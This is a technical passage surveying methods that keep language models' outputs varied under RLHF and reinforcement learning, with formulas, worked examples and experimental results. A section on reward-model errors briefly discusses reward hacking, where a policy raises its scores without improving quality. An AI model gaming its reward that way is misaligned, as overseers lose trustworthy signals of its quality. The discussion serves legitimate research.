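RLHF also has more protection, since developers usually keep the KL penalty that many RLVR recipes drop. In theory, a large enough β holds the policy close to the reference policy, preserving most of its variety. But when Kirk and colleagues increased β in their summarisation experiments, the variety among summaries of the same post fell, and the summaries also got worse, as expected. Neither the formula for the best policy nor the theorem on self-reinforcing updates predicts this loss of variety. Under the formula, a very large β should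 bring back the SFT model, which was more varied, and in the theorem the penalty is what preserves the starting ratios. Kirk and colleagues offer no explanation, and conclude that improving the trade-off may take more sophisticated methods than adjusting β.

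## Changing the penalty that holds the policy near its starting point

### A larger β

The smallest change to the penalty is to raise β. This holds the policy closer to the reference policy, but the policy then learns less from the scores. A higher β also preserves only the variety that the reference policy already has. If the reference policy suggests tea 1% of the time, the best policy in the 60/40 case suggests it less than 1% of the time at every β, even though 40% of people want it.

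Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether raising β helps preserve diversity. Kirk and colleagues found less variety among summaries of the same post when they increased β. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on a public set of human comparisons and found that raising β from 0.1 to 1 brought the policy closer to the reference policy and increased its measured entropy from 0.92 to 1.05. The formula predicts an increase in entropy, but this one is small for a tenfold rise in β.

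### An entropy bonus

The KL penalty already contains an entropy term with weight β. An entropy bonus adds more of it, with its own weight γ:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · H(π)

The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+γ)) · exp(r(y)/(β+γ))

The bonus makes reward differences count for less, as a larger β does, but it also flattens the reference policy, which a larger β can't do. If two correct methods have equal rewards and one is 100 times as common as the other under the reference policy, setting γ equal to β makes the exponent on the reference policy ½ and reduces the ratio to 10. The bonus also makes rare bad responses more common relative to ordinary ones.

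Small bonuses barely change the optimum. In the 60/40 case with an even reference policy and β = 0.1, a bonus of γ = 0.01 raises tea's share from 1.7% to 2.4%, and γ = 0.1 raises it to 12%. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that the bonuses used in reinforcement learning tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than the ones they needed to restore variety.

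### Constant entropy and similar images

An entropy bonus also relies on entropy falling when variety does. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, describe image generators for which this is not true. These are flow models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step the network predicts a mean, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise around it. The entropy of the step is

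H = (d/2) · log(2πe · σ²)

where d is the number of dimensions and σ² is the variance of the added noise. A fixed schedule sets σ², and training only moves the mean, so the entropy can't change. But if training steers every starting point towards the same sort of portrait, the portraits will look alike however noisy the steps are.

Tan and colleagues trained FLUX.dev, an open image model, with GRPO against PickScore, a reward model for images. They generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and measured variety as the distance between the images' features in DINO, a separate vision encoder.

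| Training | PickScore | Variety (DINO) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.226 | 0.70 |
| GRPO | 0.243 | 0.54 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.61 |
| GRPO with ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 0.53 |
| GRPO with perceptual entropy bonus | 0.239 | 0.69 |
| Perceptual entropy in the reward, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.66 |
| Perceptual entropy in the reward, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.78 |

The ordinary bonus preserved no variety, as expected, since it rewards a constant. Tan and colleagues instead use *perceptual entropy*. They decode both the noisy sample and the predicted mean into images, pass them through an encoder, and measure how far apart their features are. Despite its name, this measure behaves roughly like a variance, and it is large when the noise visibly changes the image. Maximising it directly made training unstable, so they add it to the reward with a weight λ. At λ = 0.10 the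 images were more varied than the base model's, but about half of the gain in PickScore was lost.

The image result shows that steady entropy doesn't guarantee varied outputs. It doesn't show that entropy bonuses fail for text, because a language model sets its own token probabilities, so its entropy can fall, and in practice it does. Still, a language model could get a token-entropy bonus by varying its synonyms while always giving the same advice, so a bonus meant to protect variety of meaning has to measure meaning.

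### Other divergences

KL belongs to a larger family, the *f-divergences*. Each member comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · f(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Choosing f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives forward KL. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the best policy for many members of the family at once:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · h((r(y) − λ)/β)

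Here h is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For reverse KL, h is an exponential function. For forward KL, the best policy is π_ref(y) · β/(λ − r(y)), so lowering a response's reward reduces its probability far more gently than under reverse KL.

The next table shows the share of tea this formula gives in the 60/40 case with an even reference policy. It covers four penalties, including the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence and a mixture of reverse KL and a squared term, (u − 1)².

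| β | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | KL plus squared term | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 31% | 47% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.6% | 18% | 11% |
| 0.01 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 1.2% |

The penalties differ in strength at the same β, so the table is best read down each column. With forward KL, the share of tea eventually falls in proportion to β. With the other three it falls exponentially, to below one in a quadrillion in the last row. Jensen–Shannon doesn't protect minority answers here as forward KL does, although both are often described as "mass-covering" penalties.

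Under all of these penalties, as under KL, responses with equal rewards keep their probability ratio from the starting policy, because h multiplies their probabilities by the same number. It is therefore unclear why forward KL should help in RLVR, where correct answers all get the same reward.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents forward KL as a remedy that could work in principle when a policy leaves out correct answers. The formulas above assume that the policy can represent any distribution, which a real network can't. For pass-or-fail rewards, the natural target is the reference policy with the wrong answers removed. Reverse KL to this target is infinite for any policy that ever makes a mistake, so the standard objective can't target it directly. When the network can't fit its target exactly, reverse KL favours concentrating on outputs that are very likely to be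 valid, even if that leaves out other correct answers. Forward KL to the same target is finite and penalises the policy for leaving correct answers out.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment in this area, reported in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and SQL (database queries). Their method first has the reference policy attempt every problem several times, then splits the problems by how often it solves them. Training uses only the reward on problems the reference policy has not mastered, and only a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty on those it solves almost every time.

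The forward KL version needs only stored samples, which saves computation because the reference model doesn't have to run during training. For each mastered problem, the method draws one more response from the reference policy and keeps the problem in the mastered set only if that response is correct. Minimising forward KL on these responses amounts to supervised training on the model's own earlier correct answers, which Li and colleagues describe as rehearsal.

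Both pass@1 and pass@k were higher than with GRPO. Models trained with reverse KL or with no penalty solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of divergence is a primary cause of diversity collapse. But their method differs from GRPO in both the divergence and the restriction to mastered problems, so its advantage can't be credited to the divergence alone. The restriction may matter a lot, because holding the policy to its old answers makes more sense where those answers were right, and in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, forward KL did worse than reverse KL on mathematics.

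The choice of divergence also determines how sensitive the policy is to errors in the reward model. Ignoring the adjustment of λ, Wu and colleagues' formula implies that a small reward error δ changes a response's probability by a fraction of about δ/β under reverse KL. Under forward KL, this fraction is multiplied by π(y)/π_ref(y), so a response that training has made ten times as common is ten times as sensitive to errors in its score, and one made a tenth as common is a tenth as sensitive. Under KL plus the squared term, every response is less sensitive than under reverse KL.

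This sensitivity affects the guarantees that Wu and colleagues prove for *online* RLHF, in which the policy keeps collecting new comparisons as it learns. For every divergence covered by their formula, total regret (the accumulated shortfall from the best policy) grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The bound is tighter for the squared-term mixture than for reverse KL, and looser for forward KL. Each divergence has its own best policy, so lower regret doesn't mean better or more varied responses. Wu and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with ten possible actions and no language model, and they didn't measure variety.

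### Preference matching

All of these penalties pull towards the reference policy, including its biases. Xiao and colleagues therefore asked which penalty would make response probabilities equal preference shares. If the penalty depends only on a response's own probability, there is essentially one answer, an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no reference policy:

E[r(y) − log π(y)], with the optimum π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

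In the 60/40 case, the gap of 0.41 points makes the policy suggest coffee 60% of the time and tea 40%, regardless of how often the reference policy suggested either. When 51% of people prefer coffee, the policy suggests it 51% of the time. However, as calculated earlier, fewer people get their preferred drink on the first request than under standard RLHF.

The drinks example has only two responses. A language model has far more, and most of them are nonsense. Suppose the reward model scores every nonsense string 20 points below a good answer, which makes each one about 500 million times less likely. OPT-1.3B, one of the models in the experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows 3 × 10²³ strings of only five tokens. Together they would take nearly all the probability. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B on the plain objective, the text was unreadable, with a perplexity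 of 2,344 compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each position.)

The practical version, *conditional preference matching*, reintroduces the reference policy as a filter. Responses whose probability under the reference policy exceeds a threshold get the pure entropy term, and all others get the ordinary KL term. In theory, the relative probabilities of the responses above the threshold then match their relative preference shares. The experiments used thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. No complete answer of a hundred tokens is that probable, so the thresholds presumably applied to single tokens, and the theorem about whole responses doesn't carry over directly.

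Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and compared the policy's relative probabilities for them with the preference implied by the reward model. At β = 1, their method reduced the KL divergence between the two from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A divergence of 1.57 is still far from a match. A policy that always chose a response preferred by only 21% of people would have about the same divergence. For Llama-2-7B, the closer match also didn't make responses more varied as measured by entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while average length rose from 108 to 254.

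The filter also doesn't stop the policy from favoring opinions that can be worded in many ways, because the objective matches shares for individual responses rather than for opinions. If there are nine ways of suggesting coffee and one of suggesting tea, and the reward model scores each wording as before, the best policy suggests coffee 93% of the time.

### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference policy but give the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights. Their method, *Soft Preference Learning* (SPL), maximises

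E[r(y)] + α · H(π) + β · Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y)

The weight α controls how evenly the policy spreads probability across responses, and β controls how strongly it is pulled towards responses that were likely under the reference policy. Standard RLHF sets α = β. SPL is equivalent to the KL penalty plus an entropy bonus with weight α − β, but it uses much larger bonuses than usual. For two responses, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p(y)^(1/α), where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y.

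In the 60/40 case with β = 0.1, this gives the following shares for coffee.

| α | Even reference policy | Reference suggests coffee 80% | Reference suggests coffee 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard RLHF) | 98.3% | 99.6% | 93.5% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 94% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 75% | 63% |
| 1 | 60% | 63% | 57% |

At α = 1, the policy comes close to the true shares from any of the three starting points. But the exponent on the reference policy is then only 0.1, so a string that is 10⁵⁰ times less likely than a normal sentence under the reference policy counts as only 10⁵ times less likely. This weakens the protection against nonsense. Slocum and colleagues got their best results between α = β and α = 1.

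SPL acts like a temperature on whole responses, whereas ordinary sampling temperature flattens the distribution over each next token. Suppose 60% of responses begin with A and continue in one of ten equally likely ways, so each has a probability of 6%. The other 40% begin with B and always continue the same way, which makes the B response the most common. A token temperature of 2 raises its probability to 45%, the opposite of the intended effect, while a temperature of 2 on whole responses cuts it to 21%.

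In their experiments, Slocum and colleagues used a DPO-style loss, which needs no sampling during training. They trained Mistral-7B on human comparisons of chat responses with different values of α, and compared the results with DPO sampled at different token temperatures. SPL gave the better trade-off for all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. Compared with better sampling methods, which exclude unlikely tokens, SPL was better on six of the nine. Quality fell as α rose, but most responses remained intelligible even at very high values.

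In a second experiment, models were trained on preference data and tested on mathematics. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school mathematics problems, SPL was 10% better when each model had 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with 84. This is evidence that changing preference training can help problem-solving, but it comes from an offline method. In online RLHF, the policy generates its own training data, so the self-reinforcement described in the previous section could still reduce its diversity.

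### When to match preference shares

Matching is reasonable when people disagree because they want different things, as with drinks, plots or political priorities. Xiao and colleagues propose it only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste. A policy that gave wrong answers about drug doses as often as raters chose them would be dangerous.

Some disagreement between raters is error, even on matters of taste. In the human comparisons that Slocum and colleagues used for chat, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite work that attributes much of this to random noise. If all of it were noise and every rater were equally reliable, each would choose the worse response about a quarter of the time. A policy that matched the share of raters preferring each response would then give the worse of two responses equally often. Standard RLHF at β = 0.1, with a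 reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, would do so about once in 77,000 cases, because the standard penalty exaggerates the majority preference and so cancels out individual mistakes, as a vote does.

The same exaggeration suppresses the preference of a real 25% minority, and the reward model gives identical scores in both cases. No penalty in this section can separate real disagreement from rater error, because each depends only on the policy and the reference policy. A developer could set α high for prompts about opinions and low for prompts about facts, but would have to judge which prompts are which. Collecting repeated judgements from the same rater would also help, since raters should repeat a real preference but usually won't repeat a mistake.

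### Averaging weights

The last method leaves the penalty alone and changes the network after training. Dang and colleagues average each weight of a late checkpoint with the corresponding weight of an early one:

w = δ · w_early + (1 − δ) · w_late

They usually set δ to ½. The averaged model costs no more to run than either original.

In a simple model with one adjustable score per response, averaging an early and a late checkpoint has the same effect as increasing β. If the early checkpoint is the reference policy and the late one is the best policy under the KL objective, averaging their scores with weight δ on the early one gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y) · exp((1 − δ) · r(y)/β). With δ = ½, this is the optimal policy for 2β. In the 60/40 case with an even reference policy, averaging the β = 0.1 policy with its starting point gives coffee 88% of the time. If networks behaved like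 this, averaging could only increase variety by giving up reward.

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on worked solutions to mathematics problems for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. They then averaged the weights of an early and a late checkpoint, and the resulting model beat the late checkpoint on pass@1 and the early checkpoint on pass@k. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it did 5–7% better than the late checkpoint when a majority vote or a reward model chose among several answers.

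They explain the gain with a bound on average pass@k. If ρ is the success rate on a problem, then

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(average of 1 − ρ)² + variance of ρ]^(k/2)

For k = 2, the two sides are equal. So if two policies have the same average error, the one whose success rate varies more between problems has a lower pass@2. In the experiments, a higher sampling temperature reduced the variance but increased the average error, while weight averaging reduced both.

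It also gave GRPO a better starting point than the early checkpoint with the highest pass@4, so stopping supervised training sooner did not work as well. But all of these averages combined supervised checkpoints, and the later reinforcement learning used automatic checks. To apply the idea after RLHF, a developer would average the trained policy with the reference policy. These results don't show whether that would also avoid the trade-off between reward and variety, because a learned reward can change the network in ways that supervised training on correct solutions doesn't.

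## Correcting the reward for how probable a response already is

Under any of the divergence penalties in the previous section, a correct approach that starts out rarer than an equally rewarded one stays rarer. Another group of training methods changes the reward instead, giving a higher reward to a good response that the model seldom gives than to an equally good one that it gives often.

The log-ratio formula for the best policy shows how much more. Two responses end up equally probable when

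r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β · [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

Suppose the reference policy gives two equally good responses probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02. With equal rewards, the first remains 15 times as probable as the second. At β = 0.1, the second needs an extra reward of 0.1 · log 15, or about 0.27, to become equally probable.

### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues build this condition into a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It adjusts the rewards of a batch of sampled responses in three steps:

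1. A threshold τ separates good responses from the rest.
2. The good response with the highest probability under the reference policy becomes the *anchor*, z.
3. Every good response y gets the reward r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]. Responses below the threshold keep their own rewards.

Suppose both good responses in the example have a reward of 1, and the other 68% of responses are wrong and get 0. The common response is the anchor, so its added term is zero and its reward stays at 1. The rarer response gets 1.27. The best policy then gives each good response a probability of almost exactly 50%, whereas the original rewards would lead to 94% for the common one and 6% for the rarer one.

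The target distribution is uniform over all responses above the threshold. How far above the threshold a response scores makes no difference, because all of their rewards start from the anchor's reward. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that MARA amounts to a change in the KL penalty. For a response above the threshold, the penalty uses the anchor's reference probability instead of the response's own, so a rare response with a high score is penalized much less than usual for moving away from the reference policy.

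This balance requires the added term and the KL penalty to be on the same scale. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation but doesn't rescale the penalty. If the standard deviation stayed at 0.5, the added term would double, and the rarer response would end up about 15 times as common as the anchor. In their chat experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues used MARA with an RLOO-style algorithm, which subtracts the average of the other rewards from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

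In the MARA paper's simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random, and either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. Without MARA, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model was already more likely to give. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often, and their rewards were as high as in ordinary training.

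The gains were less clear in a drug-discovery task, where a small model proposes molecules and a program scores them. On one version of the task, MARA found 6,834 different molecules with scores above 0.80, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, REINVENT. On a harder version with a stricter threshold, REINVENT's best setting found slightly more molecules than MARA's best setting did.

### Differential smoothing

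In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of variety to two biases. *Selection bias* arises because training can reward a correct response only if it samples that response. In eight attempts, a response with a probability of 30% has a 94% chance of appearing at least once, and one with a probability of 2% has a 15% chance. *Reinforcement bias* means that each correct response gains probability in proportion to what it already had, even if training samples them all. Reinforcement bias alone leaves the ratio between two correct responses unchanged, so selection bias causes the drop in the rarer one's probability relative to the other.

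Their remedy, differential smoothing, treats correct and incorrect responses differently:

correct: r(y) − γ_p · log π_ref(y)

incorrect: r(y) + γ_n · log π_ref(y)

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a rare correct response gains the most and a rare error loses the most. Under the best policy, the probability of a correct response is proportional to π_ref(y) raised to the power 1 − γ_p/β. Setting γ_p to β gives the same uniform target as MARA. Setting it to β/2 reduces the 15-fold gap in the example to about 4-fold, and setting it above β makes the response that was rarer under π_ref the more probable one.

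Gai and colleagues adjust the rewards for correct and incorrect responses in opposite directions because variety among errors has no value. An ordinary entropy bonus also makes rare errors more common, which lowers accuracy, and this is only worthwhile when a problem has many correct solutions. In their experiments, an entropy bonus lowered pass@8 by 9% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 correct solutions each. It raised pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, where the average was 15.7.

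They also present a theorem that compares differential smoothing with a bonus for every rare response, right or wrong. For any setting of that bonus, some setting of differential smoothing stays as close to the reference policy and is at least as accurate and as varied. (As printed, the inequality for variety points the wrong way, because a lower value means more variety under the paper's own definition.)

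In practice, they add the two terms to GRPO's advantages and use the probabilities of the policy that generated the responses, which made training more stable. On Countdown, this raised pass@k by about 4% for every k. Across several models and five mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose by 0.2–2.9% over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5–6.7%.

A comparison with the model before training went up to 8,192 attempts per problem. GRPO scored 9.5 points above that model at pass@1 but 3.8 points below it at pass@8192. Differential smoothing scored 12.7 points above it at pass@1 and 1.6 points above it at pass@8192. However, GRPO was ahead of differential smoothing by up to half a point between 16 and 128 attempts.

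### Inverse probability scaling

Many different texts can propose the same molecule or the same graph. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore correct for the probability of the outcome o instead of the text, and divide the reward by it:

r̃(o) = r(o) / p(o)

In ordinary training, the total effect of updates on an outcome is proportional to how often the policy samples it. Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability cancels this dependence. In the target distribution, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. If there are only two outcomes, equal rewards give them equal probabilities, and rewards of 1 and 0.5 give them 67% and 33%. Differences in reward therefore matter much less than under the standard objective, where they affect probabilities exponentially.

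The GRPO version, IPS-GRPO, estimates p(o) as the outcome's frequency in the response group. Suppose a group of eight contains six responses with valid outcome A, one with valid outcome B and one failure. The rewards become 1.33 for each A, 8 for B and 0 for the failure, which gives advantages of −0.29, +2.60 and −0.87. The update makes A less probable, although it is correct, because A already has more than its share of the probability. A floor, ε, on the estimated probability limits the largest rewards.

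When the KL penalty has a positive weight β, the best policy keeps equally good outcomes in their starting ratio. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable and that KL penalties only delay it, but their experiments do show a large practical benefit. They trained Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid answers, and measured the share of valid answers that repeated sampling recovered.

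| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean expressions that fit the observations | 10% | 61% |

On the drug-discovery task, it found 7,371 different molecules with scores above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT.

The results on causal graphs depended heavily on the settings. Recovery was only 18% with groups of 4 responses. At ε = 0.2, it was 44% with groups of 16, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64.

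Applying this to RLHF would be difficult because two chat responses are almost never identical. In a group of eight, each would have a frequency of one in eight, so all the rewards would grow by the same factor and GRPO's standardisation would cancel the correction. Before using it, a developer would have to decide which responses count as the same outcome.

Dividing a reward-model score also makes the result depend on where the score's zero point is set. Scores of 1 and 2 give target shares of 33% and 67%, but adding 10 to both changes the shares to 48% and 52%, even though the two sets of scores are equivalent under the Bradley–Terry model. The theory doesn't cover negative scores, which reward models often produce.

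### Uniform-correct policy optimization

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, write the desired distribution directly into the objective. For one prompt, their method, UCPO, maximises

log Z − τ · KL(u ‖ q)

Z is the total probability of all correct responses, q is how the policy divides that probability among them, and u is an even division. τ is a weight here, not a threshold as in MARA. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises an uneven split, so the unique best policy always answers correctly and gives each correct response the same probability.

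Lochab and colleagues justify this target by its robustness. If a change in conditions makes some correct responses stop working, the uniform policy has the best worst-case success rate. For example, if one of ten correct responses fails, the uniform policy still succeeds 90% of the time, while a policy that relies on a single response may drop to zero.

During training, UCPO keeps GRPO's total positive advantage but divides it differently. The i-th of n correct responses gets the share

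wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/π(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ (1/π(yⱼ))

For example, a group of four responses might include two correct ones, with current probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02. GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of +1. At τ = 0.5, UCPO gives them +0.56 and +1.44, respectively. Both advantages stay positive, unlike that of the overrepresented outcome in the previous method.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems without a KL penalty. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

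| Model | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: UCPO | Pass@64: GRPO | Pass@64: UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

The smallest model improved at 64 attempts but lost two points of pass@1. The largest improvement that Lochab and colleagues highlight, 10 points on the 2024 AIME competition, corresponds to three problems out of 30. They also measured the share of equations in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. This share was 18% under GRPO, 22% under UCPO, and 15% under GRPO with an entropy bonus.

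### Limits of a uniform target

A uniform target depends on what counts as one response. UCPO's theory treats all solutions with the same reasoning strategy as a single item, but its formula uses the probabilities of individual texts. Like preference matching, it therefore favours whatever can be worded in many ways. MARA has the same problem, as does differential smoothing when γ_p equals β.

A solution can open with any irrelevant sentence and still pass the check, so padded correct solutions far outnumber tidy ones, and a policy that sampled uniformly from all correct solutions would almost always produce padding. Real training stops long before this point but moves towards it. Longer responses also tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so a bonus for low probability of the whole text favours length.

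The network may not be able to reach the target either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* compares pairs of policies that a network can represent and shows that a small β magnifies any difference in accuracy. Suppose a varied policy is correct 99% of the time with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference policy, and a narrow one is correct 99.5% of the time with a divergence of 4. The narrow policy scores higher on the standard objective whenever β is below about 0.0017. MARA's added term shrinks with β, so it does little to prevent this.

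### When the reward model is wrong

When responses can be checked automatically, the check determines which ones get the bonus. A reward model only gives scores, so these methods also need a threshold for which responses count as good. MARA's chat experiment sets the threshold at an upper percentile of the sampled rewards, so some responses always count as good, even if all of them are poor.

A high score is also more likely to be a mistake when the response is rare. Suppose half of a model's common responses are good but only 1% of its rare ones are, and the reward model gives high scores to all the good responses and 2% of the bad ones. Then 98% of the high-scoring common responses are good, but only about a third of the high-scoring rare ones are. The real gap is probably larger, because reward models tend to make more mistakes on text unlike their training data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking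 in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that *reward hacking*, in which scores rise without quality improving, gets worse as the policy moves away from that data.

Adding a bad response to the first example, with a reference probability of one in a million, shows how this affects MARA. If the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 1, like the two good responses, the standard objective leaves its probability at about three in a million, while MARA raises it to a third. However, MARA limits the damage from a very large mistake. If the bad response scores 4, the standard objective gives it nearly all the probability, while MARA still gives it a third. This limit applies to each response separately, so several hundred bad responses above the threshold would still take nearly all the probability from the two good ones.

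*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the KL penalty as a widely used defence against reward hacking. MARA weakens this defence for high-scoring responses, some of which the reward model has overrated. Even in RLVR, weakening the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference policy often leads to reward hacking or lower pass@1, according to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration.

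GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA with a learned reward by training Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English chat prompts. They then sampled ten responses to each prompt in a separate set and scored them with a second reward model not used in training. "Distinct answers" estimates how many of the ten responses differed in substance.

| Training | Training reward | Second reward model | Wording (EAD) | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
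|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA scored slightly below RLOO on the reward model used for training but above it on the second one. Increased reward hacking would be expected to produce the opposite pattern. Ignoring score differences above the threshold may have helped by reducing the incentive for the policy to reach the highest scores. Forward-KL MARA led RLOO on both the second reward model and distinct answers, each time by about twice the standard error of the difference. The reverse-KL version's leads were smaller.

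In this test, MARA made wording more varied, but embedding distance was no higher than with ordinary training and stayed below the starting model's. These results only partly support GX-Chen and colleagues' claim on their project page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. The evidence on quality is also limited, because both reward models belong to the Skywork family and may share mistakes, and no people rated the responses.

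A developer could also give less weight to doubtful scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes SignCert-PO, which identifies responses with unreliable rewards and reduces their influence on the update. For image generators, *GARDO* (2025) combines a defence against reward errors with a bonus for unusual images that also score well. It measures how unusual an image is by comparing it with other samples. The next section covers this approach for text.

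### Training under an uncertain reward

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, make uncertainty about the reward the reason for variety. A developer may not know what a particular user wants, or whether a reward model is right. Their method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), uses a distribution over reward functions and maximises

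E[max(R(y₁), …, R(yₙ))]

The average is over reward functions R drawn from that distribution and over sets of n responses from the policy. For each R, only the response with the highest reward in the set counts.

In the earlier drinks example, the user has a 60% chance of wanting coffee and a 40% chance of wanting tea. Let n be 2. A suggestion gets credit only for what it adds to the set, so if both samples suggest coffee, neither gets any. On average, a coffee suggestion gets 0.6 times the chance that the other sample is tea, and a tea suggestion gets 0.4 times the chance that the other is coffee. These averages are equal when the policy suggests coffee 60% of the time.

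ROSA gives common responses less reward without calculating their probabilities, because another sample has often already supplied the same answer. With larger sets, the split in this example becomes more even, at 55/45 for n = 3 and 51/49 for n = 8. With n = 1, the policy always suggests coffee. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that if several reward functions are equally likely and each favours a different single response, the best policy gives those responses equal probability for any n of 2 or more. That policy gives zero probability to responses that no reward function favours, whereas an entropy bonus leaves every response some probability.

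They illustrate this in a simulation with two good responses and one bad one. ROSA's updates pointed only towards higher reward and more variety, while entropy and diversity bonuses could favour a more varied policy over one with a higher average reward. They also report good results on language-model reasoning.

For RLHF, a developer could train separate reward models on different groups of raters, or train several on the same data and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. But models trained on the same data may disagree because some are wrong. If four out of five score a sensible answer highest and one scores nonsense highest, ROSA with n = 2 suggests the nonsense 20% of the time.

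Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, respond to uncertainty by lowering the reward. They keep the KL penalty and derive a pessimistic reward from the distribution of possible scores:

r̃(y) = −β · log E[exp(−r(y)/β)]

Pessimism doesn't always reduce variety. In the drinks example, with scores of 1 for the drink the user wants and 0 for the other, an even reference policy and β = 0.1, the pessimistic reward leads to 60% coffee and 40% tea, while the average reward would give 88% and 12%. The pessimistic reward makes the sensible answer only four times as attractive as the nonsense one, but the KL penalty keeps nonsense rare because the reference policy almost never writes it.

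The pessimistic reward penalizes responses on which the reward models disagree. Suppose one response scores 2 with all five models, and another scores 3 with four of them and −2 with the fifth. Both average 2, but at β = 0.1 the second response's pessimistic reward is −1.84, low enough to eliminate it. This is the right result if the fifth model's low score reflects a dangerous error, but if the five models represent five groups of users, four of the groups lose the answer they liked best.

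## Rewarding responses for differing from one another

Most of the reward corrections in the previous section depend on how probable a response is. A developer can instead compare the responses in a response group and favour those that differ from the rest. This requires a diversity score d for each response, such as the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning, and a rule for combining d with the quality score r.

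### Adding, multiplying and gating

The simplest rule adds the two scores, r + λ · d, where λ is a weight. Another multiplies them, r · d. Suppose a model gives five responses to a request for a joke. Three tell the same good joke, one tells a different and slightly weaker joke, and one is nonsense. The table shows how far each response's combined score is above or below the average of the five, which determines whether the update makes that response more or less probable.

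| | r | d | Quality only | Added, λ = 1 | Added, λ = 2 | Multiplied | Added above a threshold, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common joke (each copy) | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.14 | −0.06 | −0.26 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Rare joke | 0.7 | 1 | +0.04 | +0.34 | +0.64 | +0.28 | +1.04 |
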